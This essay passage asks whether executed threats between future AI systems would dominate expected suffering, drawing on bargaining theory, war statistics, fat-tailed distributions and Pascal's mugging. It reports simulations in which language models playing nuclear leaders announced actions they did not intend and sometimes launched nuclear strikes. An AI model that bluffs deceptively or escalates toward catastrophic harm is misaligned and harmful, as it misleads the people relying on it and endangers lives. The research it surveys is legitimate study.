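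In a commitment problem, two sides may know of a deal they both prefer but fail to reach it because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon's main example is a state that is growing stronger. It would promise not to exploit its future strength in return for peace now, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise and may prefer to fight now. A target of extortion faces the same problem if conceding would strengthen the threatener, which could then demand more.

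Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that sudden jumps in AI capabilities would make such problems especially likely between AI systems and humans. Rival AI systems that improve at different speeds could have the same problems. These might fade by the time the systems control many galaxies, if technology has stopped improving by then and neither side expects to overtake the other.

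**Incompatible commitments.** One system may bind itself to refuse all threats while another binds itself to execute every threat that a target refuses. Each commits so that the other will see the commitment in time and adapt. If each independently commits too early in 1 per cent of encounters, their commitments conflict in 1 in 10,000. Higher stakes give both a reason to wait, or to make their commitments conditional on what the other has done, but also increase the reward for committing first.

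Fearon found a further explanation, that some issues can't be divided, less convincing. States can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, or they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. AI systems should find such arrangements even easier. He also set aside wars ordered by leaders who get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Those wars may matter more here, because such a leader resembles a target that refuses to give in to a threat whose victims it doesn't care about.

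These failures don't matter if the threatener doesn't see conflict as a loss to itself, a possibility that Clifton and colleagues treat separately. A spiteful system might enjoy carrying out a threat. But it would also have little reason to stop once the target had given in, and much of the resulting suffering would be due to cruelty rather than to the threat.

### Evidence from states

The best historical data come from *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011), a collection of 210 cases in which one state threatened another with military force unless it changed something. The targets complied in full in 87 cases (41.4 per cent) and partly or not at all in the other 123.

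This is a compliance rate, not an execution rate. Sechser recorded whether the challenger used force during each episode, but the article doesn't report how often challengers did so after a refusal. A rate calculated from the data would also need careful interpretation, because Sechser included threats that may have been insincere, either because the challenger never meant to follow through or because it had decided to attack whatever the target did. He kept these cases because threats often look insincere only in hindsight.

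States can also often get what they demanded by carrying out a threat, which many AI threateners could not do. More than half of Sechser's cases involved territory, which a challenger can seize if the target won't hand it over. After Saddam Hussein rejected the American threat of 1990, the United States and its allies drove his army out of Kuwait and got what they had demanded. An AI system that creates suffering to punish a refusal gains nothing comparable. Historical rates might therefore overestimate how often threats of this kind would be carried out.

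In the simple game, targets are more willing to concede when the threatened harm is greater. But Sechser found that more powerful challengers succeeded less often. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases (18.2 per cent) against targets without them, while challengers with no such advantage succeeded in 81 of 177 (45.8 per cent). Challengers with higher military spending than their targets succeeded in 36.2 per cent of cases, compared with 59.6 per cent for other challengers.

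Sechser warns that these simple comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases. For example, powerful states may make bigger demands. He suggests that a powerful challenger raises the reputational stakes, which gives the target more reason to stand firm. In the game's terms, d rises with S. Targets may also have doubted that anyone would use nuclear weapons over these disputes, and only one of the six successful threats, made by the Soviet Union against France in 1956, could plausibly have involved them.

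No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so none of the 27 failed threats by challengers with a nuclear advantage ended in a nuclear attack. This fits the view that agents rarely carry out the worst harm available to them. But even if all 27 had been explicit nuclear threats, a true execution rate of 10 per cent would still produce no attacks about 6 per cent of the time. It would take about 3,000 refused threats without an execution to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and there haven't been that many refused threats of mass destruction.

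### Experiments with language models

Researchers can run many more trials with AI systems. Payne (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then simultaneously and privately chose an action, anything from surrender to an all-out nuclear launch. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

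The models sometimes announced actions they didn't intend to take, and their threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but happened. Payne also found that conflict escalated faster when both sides were highly credible, whereas in the simple game a more credible threat makes the target more likely to concede.

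This is some evidence against assuming that AI targets will give in when the stakes are high. It doesn't provide an execution rate, because a model that escalates after a refusal may not be carrying out its threat. Payne's simulation also randomly replaced some chosen actions with more aggressive ones, to represent accidents. The models were playing a game that one side would win, in scenarios loosely based on the Cold War, so they may have been imitating what people have written about nuclear crises. The same models might behave differently if they controlled real resources and expected to deal with each other again.

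*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies threats from the target's side. It tests whether a language model can be made to treat a threat to burn money exactly as it treats a threat to spend the same money on hurting the person it represents. This surrogate goal works like Baumann's platinum sphere.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead, and in a third version it makes a pointless threat. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old models by 2026.

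Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on example responses, made the model's reactions to the two kinds of threat match most closely. A method with three separate prompts came a close second: the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites that threat as the ordinary one, and then makes a decision from a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning.

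Oesterheld and colleagues took an early step by showing that a model can respond in the required way in short scenarios with two options. For a surrogate goal to protect a superintelligent system, the threatener would also have to believe that the target really cares about the surrogate. Even then, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat in the tested version, because the target reacts equally to both.

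The experiment can't show how often agents refuse threats, let alone how often they execute them. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour. Models also gave in to pointless threats, sometimes as often as to real ones, until the researchers revised the prompt to discourage it. The rates of giving in therefore depend partly on the prompt. The threatener in each scenario is only a character in the text, so no system had to decide whether to carry out a threat after the target had refused.

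## Whether a few worst cases hold most expected suffering

The argument from scale depends on both the execution rate and premise 3, that severity is fat-tailed. Baumann's extreme outcome dominance hypothesis applies this idea to the future as a whole. Under this hypothesis, a small share of futures, the worst ones, accounts for most expected suffering. The hypothesis covers suffering from every source, so it could be true because of executed threats, badly treated digital workers, or something nobody has thought of yet.

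### Measuring the concentration

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, of which 99 contain 10 units of suffering each and one contains 1,000. The worst 1 per cent of futures then contains 1,000 of the 1,990 units, or just over half. Baumann uses this measure in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, with cut-offs at the worst 1, 5 and 10 per cent. One version of his hypothesis is that the worst 1 per cent of futures contains more than 50 per cent of expected suffering, which is narrowly true in this example. Another is that the worst 5 per cent contains more than 80 per cent. He accepts that these thresholds are arbitrary.

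He also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and it approaches 1 if a tiny share of futures contains all of it. Baumann would count a value of at least 0.75 as support for the hypothesis. For comparison, he puts the Gini coefficient of global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

### Futures and world states

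The result depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. Baumann thinks that ranking futures by how much suffering they turn out to contain is often the wrong approach for deciding what to do. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the universe contains a million times as many inhabited worlds as expected, the worst 1 per cent of futures will hold nearly all expected suffering simply because they are the largest. That gives nobody a reason to work on one problem instead of another.

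He prefers to rank *world states*. A world state describes which values have power, how well the main actors cooperate, and what technology they have at a chosen time. That time could be when civilisation settles into a steady state, when transformative AI arrives, or a century or two from now. He would score each world state by the suffering expected to follow from it, averaging over everything still unknown, such as the size of the universe.

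The choice matters a great deal for threats that agents seldom carry out. Suppose 30 per cent of world states contain rival AI systems that threaten each other. Each of these states has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an executed threat that would cause a million units of suffering. If all other sources together cause 1 unit in every future, executed threats contribute 300 of the 301 expected units.

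If we rank futures by how they turn out, the worst 1 per cent contain 99.7 per cent of expected suffering, because they include every future in which an agent executes a threat. If we rank world states instead, the worst 1 per cent contain only about 3 per cent of it, because the danger is spread evenly over 30 per cent of the states. So executed threats can account for nearly all expected suffering even if Baumann's preferred version of the hypothesis is false. Both versions can also be true when threats contribute nothing, if the worst futures are bad for other reasons.

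### How the share depends on the distribution

The Pareto distribution is the standard model of a fat tail. If m is the smallest possible amount of suffering, the probability that suffering exceeds x is

P(suffering > x) = (m / x)^α

The number α is the *tail index*, and a lower α means a fatter tail. An outcome at least ten times as bad is a hundred times less likely when α is 2, but only ten times less likely when α is 1.

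For α above 1, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes hold a share of 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of expected suffering. In a Pareto distribution, the average above any cut-off is α/(α − 1) times the cut-off, so the average over all outcomes is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, m. The worst 1 per cent begin at m × 0.01^(−1/α), so their average is 0.01^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying this by their probability, 0.01, gives the formula.

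In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of suffering follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes begin 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of that curve. Weighting each outcome by its suffering moves the curve up by σ standard deviations, and the area under the moved curve beyond the original cut-off is the worst 1 per cent's share of expected suffering. This share equals Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

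The table also includes an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail:

| Distribution | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 0.33 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 81% | 0.83 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
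| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 0.97 |

The worst 1 per cent of cases hold more than half of expected suffering only if α is below about 1.18 for a Pareto distribution, or σ is above about 2.33 for a lognormal one. Many distributions that people would call fat-tailed do not meet these conditions.

The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to how much the very worst cases hold. It is 0.50 for both the exponential distribution and the Pareto with α = 1.5, although the worst 1 per cent of cases hold nearly four times as large a share of expected suffering under the Pareto. A lognormal with σ = 2 easily passes Baumann's Gini test but fails both of his other tests.

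### Why future suffering might be lognormal

Baumann finds it plausible to model future suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how much conflict there is and which values are influential. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so the logarithm of future suffering would be approximately normal, and suffering itself approximately lognormal.

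Modest uncertainty about each factor is enough to concentrate much of expected suffering in a few worst cases. Suppose suffering is the product of four independent lognormal factors, each with about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three of its median. The σ for each factor is then about 1.1. Because variances add, the σ for the product is about 2.2, and the worst 1 per cent of cases hold about 45 per cent of expected suffering. If each factor is uncertain by a factor of ten instead, the σ for the product is 4.6 and the worst 1 per cent hold about 99 per cent.

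Baumann isn't sure that the suffering expected from different world states spans more than about six orders of magnitude, and he gives this as a reason to doubt that the future is unusually dominated by extremes. But even a range of six orders of magnitude is compatible with a few worst cases holding most expected suffering. If 95 per cent of world states in a lognormal distribution fall within that range, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1 per cent hold 88 per cent of expected suffering. If 99.9 per cent fall within it, σ is 2.1 and the share is 41 per cent.

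However, the lognormal model could easily be wrong in the tails, where errors matter most, because the approximation is usually worst there when there are only a few factors. Some factors also have upper limits, such as the proportion of minds that suffer, which can't exceed 100 per cent. The factors may not be independent either. A breakdown in cooperation could raise several of them at once, which would increase σ, while agents might execute larger threats less often, which would reduce it.

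### What war deaths suggest

Baumann looks for precedents in other kinds of harm, and the best data are on war. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths. Clauset illustrates a power law (the form of a Pareto tail) by imagining a country where people's heights follow one but have the same average as those of real Americans. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

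Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and got an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. This is the exponent of the probability density, which is always one more than the tail index, so α is about 0.53. (Confusing the two is easy, and it matters: a tail index of 1.53 would give the worst 1 per cent of wars only about a fifth of the deaths.)

Other estimates are similar. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and fitted a tail to the 331 with more than 25,000 casualties. Their estimates imply an α between about 0.63 and 0.67. Because historians' figures for ancient wars are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis on 100,000 samples, each with up to a tenth of these larger conflicts randomly removed. α was below 1 in more than 99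 per cent of the samples. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, used three other sets of conflict data and found density exponents of 1.54 to 1.64, which correspond to an α of 0.54 to 0.64. They found similar values for deaths in natural disasters.

These values are all below 1, so the Pareto formula does not apply to them. At α = 0.53, about 30 per cent of the wars that pass any given size also pass ten times that size. Each tenfold step up in size therefore contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the step before. If the pattern continued forever, the average death toll would be infinite.

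Whether the power law does continue is much less certain. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) found that a lognormal fitted its full distribution best, though a power law could fit the largest conflicts. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) similarly found that the lognormal was slightly better over all the data and the power law was better in the tail, and that the data were often too sparse to rule the power law out. The choice between them matters little for predictions about ordinary wars but a lot for predictions about wars bigger than any on record, because a lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

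*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted many distributions to annual conflict deaths as a share of world population. The resulting estimates of extinction risk varied enormously, with a 95th percentile of about 5 per cent. However, the observed tail begins to fall abruptly above about 0.1 per cent of world population, and Pareto distributions fitted only to that part of the data imply that extinction through conflict is astronomically unlikely. The essay gives these fits more weight because they use the data closest to extinction, but they also rest on the fewest wars.

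The tail index also depends on what one counts. According to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), the sizes of individual events within a war have a density exponent of around 2.5, which means a tail index of around 1.5. Under that distribution, the worst 1 per cent of events account for 22 per cent of the deaths. Adding up the events in each war gives the fatter tail. Whether extreme cases dominate therefore depends on whether the same deaths are counted by attack or by war.

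### Whether the pattern would hold for AI conflict

Researchers disagree even about whether the pattern has held for human wars. There were 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of large wars never changes, and 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as the second period. The quiet would have to last about another hundred years to be clear evidence of a safer world rather than luck. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* notes that Braumoeller also compared the tails before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that they are the same.

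Other methods have found changes in the distribution of war sizes. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest and identified 1950 as the most likely point at which the distribution improved. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) found changes in the early to mid-19th century. If political institutions can change the distribution for humans, it could be very different for agents as unlike us as advanced AI systems. Clauset's simulations imply that a long period without a catastrophic executed threat would be weak evidence that the average severity of threats is low.

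Asking what gives wars their fat tail is a better way to judge the analogy. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tests three explanations: large wars start with intense fighting, they last longer, or they escalate. Using annual battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008, it models each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In any further year of fighting, deaths had about a 10 per cent chance of at least roughly doubling and a 1 per cent chance of rising at least tenfold. The simulated conflicts matched the historical range of sizes only when the model included escalation.

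This is an example of Baumann's product of factors, except that the factors occur one after another. Conflict between AI systems might have the same structure if each side answered an executed threat with a larger one. A single threat is different because the threatener decides in advance how much harm to threaten. That amount might depend on how much the target has to lose or how much hardware the threatener can spare, and neither necessarily follows a power law. If every threatener wanted as much leverage as possible, severities might cluster near the maximum. The average executed threat would then cause terrible suffering, but no small group of them would account for most of the expected suffering.

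Clauset and colleagues also found that very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, while interstate wars are about equally likely to escalate further whatever their size. They suggest that civil wars may run out of people or military capacity, whereas states can conscript soldiers, raise taxes and draw in allies. AI systems with access to new star systems would be more like states in this respect. This is a reason to expect a fat tail if such systems escalate, but it doesn't show that they will.

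The data also measure deaths per war, whereas extreme outcome dominance is about suffering per future, and one future could contain a great many conflicts. If the tail index is well above 1, summing thousands of independent conflicts makes the totals for different futures much more alike, so the worst futures hold a smaller share of suffering than the worst conflicts do. If it is below 1, the largest conflict tends to make up a large part of the total however many there are, so suffering remains concentrated in the worst futures.

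### When the average is infinite or undefined

If the distribution of suffering has a tail index of 1 or less, expected suffering is infinite. If good outcomes also have such a tail, the overall expected value is undefined, because it is the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity.

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the real future is like this. He considers a time T, perhaps a thousand or a billion years from now, so remote that we have no specific evidence about what happens afterwards. If civilisation survives until then, it may have spread into clusters too far apart for a disaster in one to affect another. Each cluster has some chance of dying out in a given period and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. The value of everything after T is roughly proportional to the clusters' combined years of existence.

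A rough calculation shows how a fat tail arises. Suppose there is one cluster at the start, and clusters found new ones exactly as often as they die out. The chance that any are left after a long time t is proportional to 1/t. If some are left, their number is typically proportional to t, so the total of cluster-years is proportional to t². The probability of a total above x is therefore proportional to 1/√x, which is a tail index of 0.5. Wilkinson then supposes that the average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad. He names the result the *Aquila game*. Its probability density in both directions is

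p(v) = a / |v|^(3/2)

for very large values v, where a is a constant.

If our prospects have this form, ordinary expected value can't rank any two actions. Suppose someone can save a child's life without changing the odds of anything that happens in the far future. Saving the child adds the same benefit to every possible outcome, so it should clearly be better. But the expected value is undefined whether or not they save the child.

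One objection is that physics probably prevents civilisation from growing forever. Wilkinson accepts that this may be true, but replies that we don't know it, and that any probability above zero of facing the Aquila game makes the whole expectation undefined, since no finite number can cancel an infinite one. He gives the same reply to the objection that a single catastrophe could destroy every cluster at once. It would also answer the objection that if clusters die out even slightly more often than they start new ones, the tail is cut short and the average is finite. Making good futures more likely than bad ones, or the reverse, doesn't make the expectation defined either, because both tails remain too fat.

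Wilkinson prefers a rule that orders each prospect's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off the same tiny probability at both ends, and compares the remaining outcomes pair by pair as the part cut off shrinks to nothing. Under this rule, saving the child is better by exactly the value of the child's life. But the rule also makes even the slightest reduction in extinction risk infinitely better than any fixed benefit today if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, and infinitely worse if it is more likely to be bad.

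The same idea can make some comparisons between sources of suffering possible. If executed threats and incidental suffering both have infinite expectations, their ratio is undefined, and so is the break-even rate. But suppose each cluster-year contains on average 3 units of suffering from threats and 1 from incidental causes, however many clusters there are. Threats then account for three-quarters of expected suffering at any cut-off on the number of cluster-years. Uncertainty about size cancels, as the number of galaxies did in the break-even formula. It would not cancel if larger civilisations had a different mix, for example because they fought more.

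### What a physical ceiling does

A war can't kill more people than exist, so the true average number of deaths per war is finite, even if the fitted tail implies otherwise. Cirillo and Taleb use world population as the ceiling on casualties. They rescale casualties so that the ceiling becomes infinite, fit a fat-tailed distribution to the rescaled data, and convert the result back to the original scale.

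Their method gives an average of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people at today's population, with a ceiling of 7.2 billion deaths. The plain average of the recorded conflicts is 17.7 million. That average is too low because the record contains none of the rare conflicts larger than any so far, which contribute heavily to the true average. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increases the estimate to 40.4 million. The change is small for human wars because the world's population is known to well within a factor of a thousand.

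The ceiling on future suffering is far less certain. A Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, a minimum of m and a sharp ceiling of H has an average equal to the square root of m × H. If the smallest executed threat fills one galaxy and the largest fills all 20 billion that Forethought estimates civilisation could affect, the average fills about 141,000. If civilisation can reach only 200 million galaxies, the average falls to about 14,000. The break-even execution rate then rises tenfold if everything else stays the same, including the evidence about AI systems and bargaining.

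The worst cases' share also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the minimum, the worst 1 per cent of cases account for about half of expected suffering. At a million times the minimum they account for 91 per cent, and at a trillion times for nearly all of it. A sceptic who points to a ceiling therefore shows only that the average is finite, and it can still be enormous and come mostly from very few cases.

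A ceiling also doesn't fully answer Wilkinson, because a 1 per cent chance that there is no ceiling makes the average infinite again. The average stays finite only if we rule out unlimited futures and assign low enough probabilities to very high ceilings.

### Baumann's verdict

Baumann concludes that common sense and real-world examples give only moderate support to focusing on extreme outcomes. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that war casualties are heavy-tailed, and that it is plausible, though not completely obvious, that people should focus on preventing the worst wars. But people who prepare for earthquakes don't focus on one that would kill half the population, and police forces spend a lot, though not everything, on the worst crimes. Human-caused suffering today doesn't obviously have one dominant source either. Factory farming is a candidate, but industrial fishing and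 insect farming might rival it.

These examples are mostly about how people set priorities, so they are weaker evidence about where the harm lies. People could be neglecting extreme earthquakes by mistake, or because such earthquakes are physically impossible. Baumann finds the arguments that future suffering is special too weak to change his initial view much. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely to be true of the suffering that actually occurs than of world states, but he leaves open how large σ is in the lognormal model. The answer depends mostly on σ, because the worst 1 per cent of cases hold 9 per cent of expected suffering at σ = 1 and 75 per cent at σ = 3.

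### Fat tails can be wide

Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering essay on fat-tailed distributions, asks what would follow if future suffering had a fat tail. He first looks at income and wealth. In 2019 the top 1 per cent of earners in the United States received about 6 per cent of all income, and the top 20 per cent received half. Wealth is more concentrated. In 2007 the richest 1 per cent held 35 per cent of it and the next 4 per cent held another 27 per cent, which is close to a lognormal distribution with σ = 2. Even for wealth, one has to count well beyond the richest 1 per cent to reach half of the total.

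The examples do support ignoring the mildest cases. The poorest 60 per cent of Americans held less than 5 per cent of the wealth, so someone trying to raise money efficiently could leave them out. But this gives much less support for ignoring everyone except a handful of the very rich.

The worst 1 per cent of futures may also have little in common. The richest 1 per cent of Americans number more than three million people, who made their money in many industries. Similarly, the worst futures could include executed threats, vast populations of suffering workers, sadistic rulers and causes that nobody has identified. Vinding's most extreme example is the frequency of words in a large collection of American English. Only 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, make up half of the text, but the most common word, "the", makes up only about 7 per cent. If sources of suffering followed this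 pattern, executed threats could be the largest single source and still account for far less than half of the total.

A defender of that claim could answer that 135 sources may share a cause. If most of them arise from conflict between AI systems, preventing conflict would deal with many at once. But that would be an argument for working on conflict in general, of which executed threats would be only one part.

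### From a large share to a priority

A large share of expected suffering doesn't by itself make something the best target for effort, because the amount of suffering that a project prevents is

suffering prevented = expected suffering at stake × fraction that the project removes

If the worst 1 per cent of futures account for 60 per cent of expected suffering, a project that removes 1.5 per cent of the suffering in those futures prevents 0.9 per cent of the total. A broader project that removes 1 per cent of the suffering in every future prevents slightly more, 1 per cent of the total. Baumann notes that the worst futures may be especially hard to influence, and that this might even be why they contain so much suffering. But a narrow focus could also prevent more than a broad one, since a problem that few people have worked on may still have easy solutions.

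Vinding argues that broad work will often reduce more suffering than focusing on one source. Persuading more people to care about reducing suffering could help against many sources at once. Each source may also have a few easy measures, so spreading effort could achieve more than pursuing ever harder measures against one. Broad research can also reveal that the supposed worst source is not the worst. He compares choosing a single priority to trying to draw the longest of a hundred tickets while knowing little about their lengths. People tend to be overconfident and to reason as if their favourite hypothesis were certain, so they probably underestimate their chance of choosing the wrong priority.

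Vinding argues that even if a few terrible futures hold most expected suffering, it doesn't follow that most effort should go to preventing those futures directly. This doesn't show that broad work is better, and he is explicit that he is describing a possibility. Someone with a reliable way to prevent executed threats that takes few resources should use it, whatever share of expected suffering those threats account for.

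Projects can also make things worse, and a fat tail increases the potential harm as well as the potential benefit. *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, another essay by Vinding, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, makes this point about human civilisation. Discussions of s-risks usually consider only how much suffering humanity's descendants might cause. Those descendants might also reduce suffering that alien civilisations would otherwise cause, so humanity's impact could be extreme in either direction. The essay tentatively suggests that, on many impartial views, the safest aim is to improve the quality of humanity's future.

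Work on threats has the same difficulty. Better technology for making commitments could help rival AI systems keep a peace treaty, but it could also help one of them commit to carrying out a threat. Suppose a project to develop this technology has a 0.02 per cent chance of preventing a million units of suffering and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a million. On net, it prevents an expected 100 units, but if the two probabilities were swapped, it would add 100.

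## How far estimates of very small probabilities can be trusted

Nobody can measure whether a project has a 0.01 or a 0.02 per cent chance of preventing an executed threat. The argument from scale multiplies such a probability by an enormous severity, so a thousandfold error in the probability matters as much as a thousandfold error in the severity. Correcting for such errors can make executed threats look either less or more important.

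### Pascal's mugging

The best-known warning about multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes involves a threat. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the number with four arrows is far larger still.

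In Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Mugging", a stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but someone who maximises expected value can refuse only if the chance that he is telling the truth is below roughly 1 in 3^^^^3, and it is hard to justify being that sure of anything. Yudkowsky considered Solomonoff induction, an idealised method in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Adding another arrow to 3^^^^3 makes the number vastly larger but takes only a few more bits to describe, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. He worried that the mugger's claim would override all the other goals of an AI system built this way, and he had no satisfactory solution.

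*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with an offer instead of a threat, because the mugger has forgotten his gun. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because he expects to gain 100 happy days and give up only one.

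Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return 100 livres the next day, but a much lower chance that he would return 20,000. Pascal loses his wallet because he later makes the mistake of agreeing to one probability for every promise, however large, and letting the mugger choose the size afterwards. A proponent of the argument from scale makes the same mistake by choosing an execution rate for threats in general and then multiplying it by the severity of the largest threat imaginable.

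A mugger also has a reason to exaggerate. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why someone who really could destroy vast populations wouldn't overstate his power tenfold and ask for ten dollars. Another objected that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making up a big enough number.

Suppose a target gives up 10 units whenever refusing would mean an expected loss of more than 10. It will then give in to threats of a million units of harm as long as more than 1 in 100,000 of the threateners can and will carry them out. If liars lose nothing by trying, they will keep arriving until they outnumber the genuine threateners by about 100,000 to one. If the target also responds to threats of a billion units, liars will make those too, until only about 1 in 100 million is genuine. The credibility of a threat falls in proportion to its size because the target gives larger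 threats more weight.

AI systems could partly avoid this problem by showing each other what they control. It is also less of a problem for the argument from scale, since the people who make it aren't threatening anyone. But they choose which futures to describe, and those with the largest numbers probably attract the most attention.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give the mugger's claim a very low probability. If the fate of N people depends on a single decision, only one person in N can make it. Anyone told that they are that person should therefore start by giving the claim a probability proportional to 1/N, a reduction called a *leverage penalty*. If the starting probability is c/N, where c is a constant, the expected number of people at stake is N × c/N = c, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

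The penalty lowers only the starting probability, and evidence can raise it again. If N is 10²⁰ and c is 1, making the claim as likely as not takes evidence that is about 10²⁰ times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Correctly predicting 67 coin tosses in a row would provide evidence of about that strength. But if N is vastly larger, no evidence that a human could take in would be enough. Yudkowsky's 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, treats this as a serious problem. Its example is a stranger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. Someone who started with a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100) would have to go on disbelieving him even after he conjured up a giant silhouette.

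Baumann describes a similar effect for work on the long-term future. A bigger future has higher stakes, but more people's decisions shape it, so each person has less influence. At first sight these two effects cancel exactly, but they would not if people alive now are in an exceptional position. Baumann suggests we are, because if the future is large, almost everyone will live after us, and we can influence them while they can't influence us.

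The leverage penalty does not directly affect whether executed threats dominate expected suffering. Out of 10²⁰ people, one may well rule a galaxy and be able to fill it with suffering, even though any particular person is very unlikely to be that ruler. The penalty applies to the claim that someone alive today can prevent the suffering. So a person could accept that threats account for most expected suffering and still doubt that their own work would make much difference.

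### Shrinking large estimates

*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator, criticises the literal use of rough estimates. One of its examples is a website that ranks beers. To stop a beer with a handful of perfect reviews from coming top, the site gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the overall average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. The less evidence behind a rating, the closer it stays to the average.

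Karnofsky argues that people should treat estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Suppose that before seeing any estimate, someone's beliefs about the value of an action follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. They then receive an estimate X whose error has a standard deviation of kX, so bigger estimates have bigger errors. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances, which gives

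adjusted value = X × σ² / (σ² + k²X²)

The adjusted value rises with X until X = σ/k, where it reaches its maximum of σ/(2k), and then falls towards zero. Karnofsky's main case has σ and k both equal to 1. He also tried an error half as large:

| Estimate (X) | Adjusted value, k = 1 | Adjusted value, k = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
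| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

On this model, a threat to harm a hundred people for ten dollars should carry less weight than a threat to harm one person, and the threat from Yudkowsky's mugger should carry almost none.

More evidence makes larger estimates credible. A second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, considers several independent, equally rough estimates that agree. Averaging four of them halves the error, which doubles both the maximum and the estimate at which it occurs. But estimates often share data and simplifying assumptions, and then averaging four reduces the error much less. For example, bargaining theory, war records and experiments with language models all provide some evidence about threats between AI systems, but applying any of them to superintelligent systems requires assumptions that could be wrong in the same way.

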